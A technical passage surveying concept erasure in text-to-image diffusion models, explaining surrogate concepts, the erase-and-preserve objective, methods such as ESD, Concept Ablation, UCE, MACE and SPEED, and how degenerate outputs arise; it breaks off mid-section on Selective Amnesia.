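# Surrogate Concepts and Degenerate Outputs in Concept Erasure for Generative Models

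## Erasing a concept from an image generator

Concept erasure changes a trained generative model so that it stops producing an unwanted concept, such as an artist's style, a celebrity's likeness, a trademarked character or nudity. Most research on it concerns text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture. Much of that work uses Stable Diffusion, a model family whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. After the edit, the model should no longer draw the erased concept, even when prompted for it by name, and should draw everything else as well as before. Most methods prevent the model from drawing the concept by teaching it to treat the concept as something else, called the surrogate.

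### Why developers edit a trained model

A developer could instead delete the unwanted pictures from the training data and train the model again. The makers of Stable Diffusion did this for version 2.0, filtering explicit images out of LAION, a collection of five billion images. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of prompts for inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a reduction of a little under half. Users also reported that the filtering may have hurt picture quality, but the cause is hard to establish because such training runs take so much computation.

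Finding the pictures to delete is also a problem. Gandikota and colleagues note that a model may have learned nudity or an artist's style from a large and unknown part of its training data. Requests also arrive over time, and Heng and Soh (2023) point out in *Selective Amnesia* that each new concept would require another full training run. The editing method in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) takes about five minutes per concept. A developer could save up requests and retrain for many at a time, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this could still require many runs.

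Simpler measures leave the concept in the model. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked unsafe images, but anyone with the public code could switch it off. Further training on data without the concept does not reliably remove it either. In *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models*, Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues (2024) removed parts of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained it further to restore its quality. The smaller model could still draw styles that were missing from the new training data, especially when it was trained to imitate the original model's outputs.

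### The retrained model as a reference

The usual standard for judging an edit is a model retrained without the concept, although few developers can afford to retrain. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) splits the training data into a part to forget and a part to retain. An edited model $f_{\text{unlearn}}$ succeeds if $f_{\text{unlearn}}(x) \approx f_{\text{retain}}(x)$ for every input $x$, where $f_{\text{retain}}$ is a model trained from scratch on the retained part alone. This definition is attractive because it covers all prompts. It fixes what the model should draw for the erased concept as well as for kept ones, so nobody has to pick a replacement.

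Cho and colleagues trained models without any Van Gogh-style pictures and then prompted them for that style. The models drew coherent pictures in a consistent but wrong style, with a lot of brown and blue, and wavy patterns in the background. This held across different random seeds in training. Two models edited to erase the style avoided it in 98% and 100% of cases, according to a style classifier, but their pictures were stylistically inconsistent or had no particular style. The benchmark contains only pictures of single objects in 50 styles, so it provides little evidence about models trained on the whole web.

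Some researchers question using a retrained model as the reference. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks because retraining removes training examples but guarantees nothing about outputs. A model trained without any pictures of Spider-Man might still produce something like him from what it learned elsewhere. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) go further and treat concept erasure as a separate task from machine unlearning. Unlearning removes the influence of particular training data, while erasure, as they define it, suppresses a concept in the model's outputs, whatever data the model learned it from.

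Both objections concern how thoroughly the concept is removed. If a retrained model can still draw Spider-Man, a developer who must prevent such pictures has to suppress the concept more thoroughly than this reference does. The reference is still a valid standard for the rest of the model's behaviour, since there is no reason that deleting the Spider-Man pictures should make the model worse at drawing dogs.

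### How a diffusion model follows a prompt

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. During training, the developer adds a known amount of noise to a real picture, and the network learns to predict that noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, following the design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Training minimises

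$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|_2^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise actually added, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ the prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$. This prediction is what most erasure methods alter: two prompts that produce the same predictions at every step lead to the same pictures.

The prompt reaches the network by way of a text encoder, a separate network that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. In Stable Diffusion the vectors then enter the image network through cross-attention layers. Each location in the picture supplies a query $Q$, and each token supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$. The layer computes

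$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The location thus receives a mixture of the tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match its query. Fixed matrices, learned in training, produce the keys and values from the text, and an editor who changes them changes what a word contributes to a picture. Other layers hold visual knowledge that does not depend on the word being there. Gandikota and colleagues show self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, contributing to the features of a car whether or not the prompt contains "car".

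Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. In training, the developer replaces the prompt at random with an empty one, $\varnothing$, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a description. At each step of generation the network makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

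$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\bigr).$$

Ho and Salimans write the same formula with $w = \alpha - 1$. With $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $\alpha = 1$ the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the sampler also moves away from the prediction made without a prompt, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains. The images then match the prompt more closely but vary less.

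An image generator learns a response to the empty prompt, roughly a picture of anything in the training data. That response enters the calculation for every guided picture, so an erasure edit that disturbs it can affect prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

### The two-part objective

Without a surrogate, the simplest edit is to reverse training so that the model gets worse at predicting noise for pictures of the unwanted concept. Kumari and colleagues tried this, with a penalty to keep the weights near their old values, and closely related concepts deteriorated. Heng and Soh had a similar problem with a variational autoencoder, another kind of generator, trained on handwritten digits. When they directly lowered the model's score for the digit 0, it still drew zeros, and its other digits became much worse. Training a model away from a concept doesn't specify a replacement, so Kumari and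 colleagues centred their method on the question "what should be generated instead?"

A surrogate answers it. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, summarise earlier methods with a two-part objective, and *CoreUnlearn* (2026) gives a version that sums over all the concepts to be kept. With $c_e$ for the erased concept, $c_s$ for the surrogate and $R$ for the retain set, meaning the prompts on which the model should behave as before, the objective is in essence

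$$\min_{\theta'}\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_s)\|_2^2}_{\text{erase}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\sum_{c_r \in R} \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_r) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_r)\|_2^2}_{\text{preserve}}.$$

Here $\theta$ are the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\theta'$ are the weights being edited. Both networks receive the same noisy latent at the same step. The erase term measures how far the edited network's prediction for a prompt with the erased concept differs from the original network's prediction for the surrogate, and training reduces this difference. If it reached zero on every latent and at every step, the edited model would generate exactly the same images for the erased concept as the original does for the surrogate. The preserve term compares the two networks on the same prompt, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to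 the erase term.

Methods differ considerably in how much the preserve term covers. In Bui and colleagues' general form, it contains a single neutral concept, such as an empty prompt. Shirkavand and colleagues describe work with no explicit preserve term, in which the developer starts from the original weights and assumes that erasure will not affect unrelated concepts. Even a large retain set is only a sample of possible prompts, and the objective does not directly constrain the model's response to any others.

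The same scheme applies to newer generators that predict a velocity (the direction in which a noisy picture should move) rather than noise. *EraseAnything++* (2026) pushes the velocity for prompts containing the erased concept towards the velocity for an empty prompt.

### Kinds of surrogate

Suppose the erased concept is the English springer, a breed of spaniel that Bui and colleagues use as a test case. The table shows what the edited model would draw for "English springer" if it satisfied the erase term perfectly.

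| Surrogate | Example | Result for "English springer" |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "English springer spaniel" | The same dog, so erasure fails |
| Another breed | "Clumber spaniel" | A Clumber spaniel |
| Broader category | "dog" | A dog of any breed, now and then a springer |
| Unrelated object | "church" | A church |
| Empty prompt | "" | An arbitrary picture |
| Noise | Random pixel values | Static, with no subject |

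Each surrogate further down the table specifies less of what a person who typed "English springer" might accept in its place, except for "church", which is specific but wrong. The empty prompt and noise are uninformative surrogates because they specify little or nothing about what should appear.

Heng and Soh give a mathematical argument for using noise as the surrogate. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that the further the surrogate's pictures are from those of the erased concept, the less likely the edited model is to produce pictures of that concept. Uniformly random pixels are easy to sample and very far from any photograph. With them as the surrogate, the digit model could no longer draw 0 but could still draw the other digits. The proof covers only how thoroughly the concept is erased and does not address whether the replacement is useful. Heng and Soh leave developers free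 to choose realistic pictures instead.

Current methods use both informative and uninformative surrogates. *EraseAnything++* uses the empty prompt. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses a language model to propose an object's broader category or, if there is no obvious one, a clearly different member of the same category. For an artist's style, it uses "a painting".

A surrogate can replace a single phrase or the whole prompt. For "an English springer asleep on a red sofa", a developer might substitute "a dog asleep on a red sofa", which keeps the scene, or map every springer prompt to the word "dog", which discards it. In *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, George, Murata and colleagues (2025) object to mapping every prompt to one fixed surrogate, because prompts that share a concept can otherwise differ greatly and the model is then changed more than necessary.

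Terminology varies from paper to paper. Many call the surrogate an "anchor". Kumari and colleagues use "target" for the concept to be removed, while Bui and colleagues use it for the replacement.

### Two different failures

An edited model can fail on prompts for the erased concept by producing degenerate outputs, which are pictures that contain neither the concept nor anything else useful. Given a prompt for a springer on a sofa, it might return static, a blank square or the same vague background it returns for every springer prompt. Some definitions of success count these outputs as successes. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), an edit succeeds if a recognition model gives the picture any label other than the erased concept, and a blank square can meet that condition.

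An edited model can also fail on prompts that the edit should have left alone. The damage may be limited to neighbouring concepts, which the model represents similarly to the erased one, such as other spaniels, or it may spread to prompts unrelated to dogs. A model can fail on the erased prompts without failing on others, and vice versa. It might return grey squares for springers but still generate Clumber spaniels correctly, or it might replace springers with well-formed generic dogs but turn every other spaniel into a generic dog too. A larger retain set might help in the second case, but it wouldn't directly help in the first, because the preserve term isn't computed on the erased prompts.

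The literature often conflates the two, partly because it uses terms loosely. "Mode collapse" usually means that a generator has lost variety and keeps producing a few kinds of picture. Rombach and colleagues list its absence as an advantage of diffusion models over older generators, so if it appears after erasure, the edit is the likely cause. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, use the term for a model they edited to remove the cartoon character Pikachu by rewarding pictures without it. Pikachu was gone from 98% of the relevant pictures, but the model passed an automated check on only 33% of pictures for unrelated prompts, compared with 88% for their own method. These figures show that the edit damaged results for unrelated prompts, but they don't measure variety.

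Two papers with the same lead author use "retention collapse" differently. In *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning*, George and colleagues define it as a sharp loss of neighbouring concepts while performance on unrelated ones appears fairly stable. In *TILDE*, George and colleagues apply the term to a model whose accuracy fell to 8% on related prompts and 49% on general ones, so its general performance was not stable. *Bi-Erasing* (2025) attributes "over-erasure and semantic collapse" to methods that only suppress a concept, which could mean either useless outputs on erased prompts or harm to everything else.

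A "degenerate solution" is a setting of the model's weights that scores well on erasure by producing degenerate outputs. The phrase is descriptive and is not a settled term in this field.

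## How training and weight edits tie an unwanted concept to its surrogate

The two-part objective doesn't specify how to compute the prediction that the edited model should imitate, which weights to change or how heavily to penalise large errors. Current practice goes back to four methods from 2023 and 2024. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and Concept Ablation train the network gradually. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes new weights in one step by solving an equation, and MACE (mass concept erasure) combines the two approaches. Researchers still compare new methods with these. For example, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD, Concept Ablation and UCE as baselines.

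| Method | What the developer supplies | Weights changed | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | The concept's name | Cross-attention layers for styles, all other layers for nudity and objects | None named |
| Concept Ablation | A surrogate, with prompts and generated pictures for it | Usually the cross-attention key and value matrices | "Cat" for Grumpy Cat, generic paintings for a style |
| UCE | Names of the erased, surrogate and kept concepts | Cross-attention key and value matrices | "Art" for a style, the empty prompt for nudity |
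| MACE | Phrases to erase, with a surrogate and eight generated pictures for each | Cross-attention key and value matrices | The broader category, or a generic word such as "sky" |

### ESD: training away from the concept

ESD needs only a short description of the unwanted concept, such as "Van Gogh". Gandikota and colleagues begin with the probability that the edited model should assign to a picture $x$:

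$$P_{\theta'}(x) \propto \frac{P_\theta(x)}{P_\theta(c_e \mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

The denominator contains the original model's implied probability that $x$ shows the erased concept. Pictures that clearly show it therefore become less likely, and $\eta$ sets how much less. By Bayes' rule, $P_\theta(c_e \mid x)$ is proportional to $P_\theta(x \mid c_e)/P_\theta(x)$, so taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

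$$\nabla \log P_{\theta'}(x) = \nabla \log P_\theta(x) - \eta\,\bigl(\nabla \log P_\theta(x \mid c_e) - \nabla \log P_\theta(x)\bigr).$$

Each gradient shows which small changes to a picture would make it more probable. A diffusion model's noise prediction is the same quantity, rescaled and with the sign reversed. Replacing the gradients with noise predictions gives the target for training:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\bigr).$$

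This is the classifier-free guidance formula with $\alpha = -\eta$. Suppose that, at one point in the latent, the original model predicts 0.2 for an empty prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh". The name raises the prediction by 0.3, so with $\eta = 1$, the usual setting, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

For each update, the edited network partly generates a picture from the concept's name. The frozen original network predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt, and the formula combines the two predictions into the target. Training then reduces the loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes as the squared difference between the edited network's prediction and the target. Gandikota and colleagues make 1,000 of these updates, each on a single picture.

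The loss has no term for preserving other concepts, so Gandikota and colleagues limit side effects by choosing which weights to train. For an artist's style, they train only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network. This version, ESD-x, acts mainly when the prompt contains the artist's name. For nudity and objects, they train all the other layers (ESD-u), because a model can draw nudity for prompts that don't mention it. When they used ESD-u on Van Gogh, it also removed features of his style from pictures in other artists' styles.

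ESD's target moves the prediction away from the erased concept without specifying a concept to replace it. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (Novello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) describes ESD as aligning the erased concept with a neutral one, which is exact only when $\eta = 0$. With $\eta = 1$, the target is as far from the empty-prompt prediction as the concept's original prediction is, but on the opposite side. Guidance during generation then enlarges the gap. If the edited model predicts −0.1 for the concept and still predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt, a guidance strength of $\alpha = 3$ gives 0.2 + 3 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −0.7. If the empty prompt were a true surrogate, both predictions would be 0.2, and so would the result at any guidance strength.

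The lack of a specified replacement matters less for styles, because the rest of the prompt still determines the subject. Gandikota and colleagues found that after they erased a style, their images kept the prompt's content and structure. When the erased concept is itself the subject, the formula doesn't specify what should replace it. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to map erased concepts to completely unrelated ones.

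### Concept Ablation: matching the surrogate's pictures

Concept Ablation requires the developer to name a destination. Kumari and colleagues recommend a surrogate that is broader than the erased concept or similar to it, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet. Bui and colleagues later automated this choice in a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(z_{0 \ldots T} \mid c_s)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(z_{0 \ldots T} \mid c_e)\bigr),$$

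where $z_{0 \ldots T}$ is the whole sequence of latents, from pure noise at step $T$ to the finished picture at step 0. The first distribution covers the sequences that the original model produces for the surrogate, and the second covers those that the edited model produces for the erased concept. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how poorly the second distribution accounts for samples from the first, and it is zero only if the two are identical.

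During generation, each latent depends only on the one before it, so the divergence splits into a sum with one term per denoising step. Each step is approximately Gaussian with a fixed variance. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means, which the noise predictions determine. The objective therefore reduces to a squared difference between noise predictions, which is the erase term of the two-part objective.

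To build the training set, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the word "cat" and generated 1,000 pictures from them. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. For styles, they used prompts about paintings and added phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh". Since only one phrase differs in each pair, the edited model should still follow the rest of the prompt. A prompt for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh, for example, should produce an ordinary painting of olive trees.

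They trained with two variants of the loss. The model-based variant compares two predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}\; w_t\,\bigl\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, t, c_e) - \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, t, c_s)]\bigr\|_2^2.$$

Here $z_t$ is a picture of the surrogate with noise added, $w_t$ is a weight for the step, and $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that training treats the second prediction as fixed. Strictly, that prediction should come from the original network. Kumari and colleagues take it from the network they are editing, to avoid keeping two large networks in memory, and assume that its prediction for "cat" stays about the same. But "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so editing the network's prediction for "Grumpy Cat" can also change its prediction for "cat", which is the target. They therefore add the ordinary training loss on surrogate prompts paired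 with their matching pictures.

The noise-based variant pairs "photo of Grumpy Cat" with a picture of some other cat and applies the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}\; w_t\,\bigl\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, t, c_e)\bigr\|_2^2.$$

The noise-based variant's target is the random noise $\epsilon$ that the developer added to the picture. In the original tests, the model-based variant converged faster and did less damage to related concepts, while the noise-based variant was worse at removing the film characters Nemo and R2D2. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024) repeated the comparison and also found the noise-based variant slower and at best about as good. This is probably because the added noise differs from one sample to the next, whereas a network's prediction averages over that variation, which gives a steadier target.

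Kumari and colleagues also compared training the key and value matrices in cross-attention, the text encoder's vector for the concept's name, and the whole image network. Changing only the name's vector preserved related concepts slightly better than changing cross-attention, but a small spelling mistake in the prompt could bring the concept back. Their 16 test tasks covered particular characters and objects, styles, and pictures memorised from the training data. Novello and colleagues later applied the method to nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.5, reducing the share of pictures with a nude body part from 67% to 12%.

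### UCE: solving for the weights directly

In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) replace training with a calculation that changes the key and value matrices in cross-attention and takes less than a minute. If the name of the illustrator Kelly McKernan yields the same keys and values as the word "art", the cross-attention layers process the two identically.

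Let $W$ be the original key or value matrix in one layer and $W'$ the edited one. Let $E$ be the set of concepts to erase and $R$ the retain set. The text encoder supplies a vector $c_i$ for each concept in $E$, a vector $s_i$ for its surrogate, and a vector $c_j$ for each concept in $R$. When a name has several tokens, UCE aligns its last token with the last token of the surrogate. The edited matrix minimises

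$$L(W') = \sum_{i \in E} \|W'c_i - W s_i\|_2^2 + \sum_{j \in R} \|W'c_j - W c_j\|_2^2.$$

The two sums are the erase and preserve terms, computed here on the outputs of one matrix instead of the network's predictions. Because every term is a squared length, $L$ is lowest where its derivative with respect to $W'$ is zero:

$$2\sum_{i \in E} (W'c_i - W s_i)\,c_i^{T} + 2\sum_{j \in R} (W'c_j - W c_j)\,c_j^{T} = 0.$$

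The superscript $T$ turns a column vector into a row, so each product such as $c_i c_i^{T}$ is a square matrix. Collecting the terms that contain $W'$ on the left gives

$$W'\Bigl(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{j \in R} c_j c_j^{T}\Bigr) = \sum_{i \in E} W s_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{j \in R} W c_j c_j^{T},$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the solution:

$$W' = \Bigl(\sum_{i \in E} W s_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{j \in R} W c_j c_j^{T}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{j \in R} c_j c_j^{T}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

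The developer repeats this for the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. The inverse exists only if the erased and kept vectors together span the whole space of text vectors, which a short list of concepts can't do. Adding a penalty $\lambda\|W' - W\|_F^2$ on the sum of the squared changes to every entry solves this problem. The penalty adds $\lambda W$ to the first bracket and $\lambda$ times the identity matrix to the second, which makes the second invertible. *Empty SPACE* (2026) includes such a term in its statement of UCE, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* sets $\lambda = 0.5$.

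For an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues use a word such as "art" as the surrogate. For nudity, they use the empty prompt and call the edit "moderation", since they want a more generic response to the word. When they erase objects such as the French horn, they leave the retain set empty to see how much other concepts change. The calculation is the same for any $s_i$, whether or not the surrogate is informative.

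UCE ties the concept to its surrogate less directly than Concept Ablation, which compares the network's final predictions for whole prompts. UCE matches the keys and values of particular tokens, so other tokens in the same prompt can still carry information about the concept.

### MACE: redirecting the surrounding words

A text encoder mixes information between words, so the vectors for the rest of a prompt about a puppy contain some information about the puppy. When Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

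MACE therefore starts with the surrounding words. It solves the same kind of least-squares problem as UCE, but $c_i$ is the vector of a word that appears beside the erased phrase, and $s_i$ is the vector of the same word when the surrogate replaces the phrase. If the erased concept is "airplane" and the surrogate is "sky", the word "photo" in "a photo of an airplane" gets the keys and values it would have in "a photo of the sky". The calculation does not change the keys of "airplane" itself, to avoid disturbing other concepts linked to the phrase.

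The next stage deals with the phrase itself. Lu and colleagues generate eight pictures of the concept and use a segmentation program to mark where it appears. They then train a small addition to each key and value matrix, in the form of a product of two much thinner matrices (a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). The loss is

$$\min \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{l} \bigl\|A^{i}_{t,l} \odot M\bigr\|_F^2,$$

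where $S$ is the set of tokens in the phrase, and $A^{i}_{t,l}$ is the attention that each location pays to token $i$ in layer $l$ at step $t$. $M$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies the two maps entry by entry. The loss is therefore the total squared attention that the concept's region pays to the concept's name.

Training in this stage only pushes attention to "airplane" towards zero and involves no surrogate. But the softmax in cross-attention makes each location's attention weights add up to one, so attention that no longer goes to "airplane" must go to other tokens in the prompt. The first stage has redirected those tokens towards "sky", so the surrogate still affects the picture through the surrounding words.

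Lu and colleagues concentrate this training on later denoising steps. In the early steps, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker is an outline that could be almost anyone, so changes there could affect other people called Paul. After training one addition per concept, they solve another least-squares problem to find a single set of matrices that reproduces each addition's output for its own concept while preserving the output for general prompts. They erased up to 100 concepts this way.

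Under their criteria for success, the output for an erased phrase should also look natural and show either the concept's broader category or something generic, such as sky. Static or a blank square would not meet these criteria.

### SPEED: forbidding changes to kept concepts

UCE and the first stage of MACE minimise a sum of erasure and preservation errors, so they can damage kept concepts somewhat to improve erasure. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the preservation error in UCE has a lower bound above zero and that the errors accumulate as the developer erases more concepts. Its own method instead requires the preservation error to be zero.

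Let the columns of $C_e$, $C_s$ and $C_R$ be the vectors for the erased concepts, their surrogates and the retain set, and let $\Delta = W' - W$ be the change to the matrix. In this notation, UCE minimises

$$\|(W + \Delta)C_e - W C_s\|_F^2 + \|\Delta C_R\|_F^2.$$

SPEED allows only changes for which $\Delta C_R = 0$. To find them, Li and colleagues decompose $C_R C_R^{T}$ into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value showing how strongly the kept concepts use it. Directions with a value of zero are ones that no kept concept uses. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, the product $P = UU^{T}$ removes everything else from a vector, so $PC_R = 0$. They then solve

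$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|(W + \Delta P)C_e - W C_s\|_F^2 + \|\Delta P\|_F^2$$

and add $\Delta P$ to the original matrix. The second term keeps the change small. The surrogate plays the same role as in UCE, with the cartoon dog Snoopy mapped to "dog", for example. Li and colleagues report erasing 100 concepts in five seconds.

The constraint can also block erasure. If Snoopy's vector were a linear combination of the kept concepts' vectors, $P$ would reduce it to zero and no permitted edit could change the output for "Snoopy". The number of free directions equals the dimension of the text vectors minus the number of independent directions that the kept concepts use, so a large and varied retain set leaves few free directions. Developers can gain more by treating directions with small singular values as free, but the outputs for kept concepts then change slightly.

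Li and colleagues try to avoid this by filtering the retain set. They compute an edit with no preserve term, measure how far it moves each candidate, and keep only the candidates it moves more than average. They then add slight variations of the vectors they kept, to protect similar concepts, and require the marker that starts every prompt to keep its original output.

### How the loss treats a distant surrogate

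All these methods use squared error to measure the distance from the surrogate. Novello and colleagues examine what happens with other measures. They replace the KL divergence in Concept Ablation with other members of a family called f-divergences, which compare two distributions by averaging a function of the ratio between their probabilities. One member is the squared Hellinger distance. For Gaussian denoising steps, and leaving out constants, it leads to the loss

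$$\mathcal{L}_{H} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\exp(-D^2)\bigr], \qquad D^2 = \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_s) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, t, c_e)\|_2^2.$$

Both losses are lowest when $D = 0$, so they specify the same destination. They differ in how strongly training pulls the edited model towards it:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{squared}} = \nabla D^2, \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}_{H} = e^{-D^2}\,\nabla D^2.$$

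With squared error, the pull grows in proportion to $D$, while with the Hellinger loss it rises at first and then fades towards zero. When two predictions differ by 0.5, the pull is 1.0 with squared error and 0.78 with the Hellinger loss, in arbitrary units. When they differ by 2, the pull is 4.0 with squared error and 0.07 with the Hellinger loss. A distant surrogate therefore causes large weight changes with squared error, whereas the Hellinger loss gives little weight to the examples with the largest disagreement. That low weight should protect other concepts, but it might slow erasure if most examples start far from the surrogate. Novello and colleagues tested the empty prompt, similar concepts and broader categories as surrogates, but chose none for being distant, so both predictions are based only on the formula.

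The experiments show that the size of the updates matters. In one example, squared error and the Hellinger loss gave comparable pictures after 500 updates, but only the squared-error run produced degenerate outputs partway through. Degenerate outputs can therefore come from the way training moves the weights, even when the surrogate is adequate.

The Hellinger loss also did less damage to other concepts. After 2,000 updates to erase Grumpy Cat, with a broader category as the surrogate, an automated classifier recognised Snoopy in 97% of the relevant pictures, compared with 70% for squared error. But it still recognised Grumpy Cat in 70%, compared with 53%, so weaker erasure may explain part of the benefit. The result for Salvador Dalí is clearer because the two losses erased his style to a similar degree, with recognition at 10% for the Hellinger loss and 7% for squared error, while recognition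 of Snoopy was 100% and 67%. In theory, the Hellinger distance tends to favour a few kinds of picture more than the KL divergence does, which could make the replacements less varied.

Novello and colleagues also compared their loss with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1, erasing Van Gogh's style and checking five other artists.

| Method | Pictures still classified as Van Gogh | Pictures by other artists classified correctly |
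|---|---|---|
| ESD | 60% | 74% |
| Concept Ablation | 20% | 78% |
| UCE | 90% | 84% |
| MACE | 80% | 88% |
| SPEED | 40% | 80% |
| Hellinger loss | 20% | 78% |

UCE and MACE kept the other styles best but left Van Gogh's recognisable in most pictures. Concept Ablation removed it far more often, and changing its loss to the Hellinger version made almost no difference here. The figures in the first column are all multiples of 10%, which suggests a small sample, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The classifier also doesn't measure whether the replacement was a good painting.

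### Flow-matching and autoregressive models

The newer generators that predict a velocity use a technique called flow matching. According to *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), ESD is "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3 because that model uses a flow-matching sampler. The obstacle lies in the existing procedure, since the mapping itself carries over. In the straight-line version of flow matching that Stable Diffusion 3 uses, a noisy latent is $z_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$ and the velocity is $v = \epsilon - x$. Eliminating $x$ gives

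$$v = \frac{\epsilon - z_t}{1 - t}.$$

For the same latent and step, the difference between two prompts' velocities is therefore the difference between their noise predictions, divided by $1 - t$. Matching velocities is the same as matching noise predictions with a different weight on each step. In terms of velocity, ESD's target becomes $v(\varnothing) - \eta\,(v(c_e) - v(\varnothing))$. By 2026, *FlowErase-RL*, a study of flow-matching models, used ESD as a baseline.

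Novello and colleagues also used their losses to map concepts to surrogates in two flow-matching models, Stable Diffusion 3 and a small version of FLUX, but the edit was less effective on Stable Diffusion 3 than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On a set of prompts likely to produce nudity, Stable Diffusion 3 generated 59 pictures with nudity before the edit and 50 after it, with either squared error or the Hellinger loss. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same kind of edit reduced the count from 95 to 17 with squared error and to 9 with the Hellinger loss. Shorter training may explain part of the gap. Novello and colleagues stopped after 250 updates on the newer models, compared with 800 on the older one, because fewer updates did less damage to picture quality and other concepts.

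Autoregressive image models generate a picture as a sequence of tokens, without denoising steps. UCE can still work on them because its equation involves only text vectors and the matrices that process them. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as applicable to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections and includes it as a baseline. The paper calls MACE inapplicable to autoregressive models because its LoRA training relies on a denoising schedule. Concept Ablation's divergence also carries over in principle, with one term per token instead of one per denoising step. Training would then bring the edited model's next-token probabilities, given the erased concept, closer to the original model's probabilities given the surrogate.

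## Why an uninformative surrogate permits useless outputs

Heng and Soh, who developed Selective Amnesia, base their argument for noise surrogates on a theorem. A blank image can meet the theorem's conditions just as well as a good picture of something else.

### From lowering a likelihood to raising one

Selective Amnesia adapts techniques from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones. In the first version, which had no surrogate, Heng and Soh chose new weights $\theta'$ to maximise

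$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{p(x \mid c_e)}\bigl[\log p_{\theta'}(x \mid c_e)\bigr] \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}\,(\theta'_i - \theta_i)^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{p(x \mid c_r)}\bigl[\log p_{\theta'}(x \mid c_r)\bigr].$$

Here $p(x \mid c_e)$ is the distribution of pictures of the erased concept, and $c_r$ stands for the concepts to keep. The first term lowers the likelihood of pictures of the erased concept. The second penalises changes to the weights, and $F_i$ makes the penalty heavier for weights that strongly affect the model's outputs. The third trains the model on pictures of the kept concepts. The original model generates both sets of pictures, so the method doesn't need the training data.

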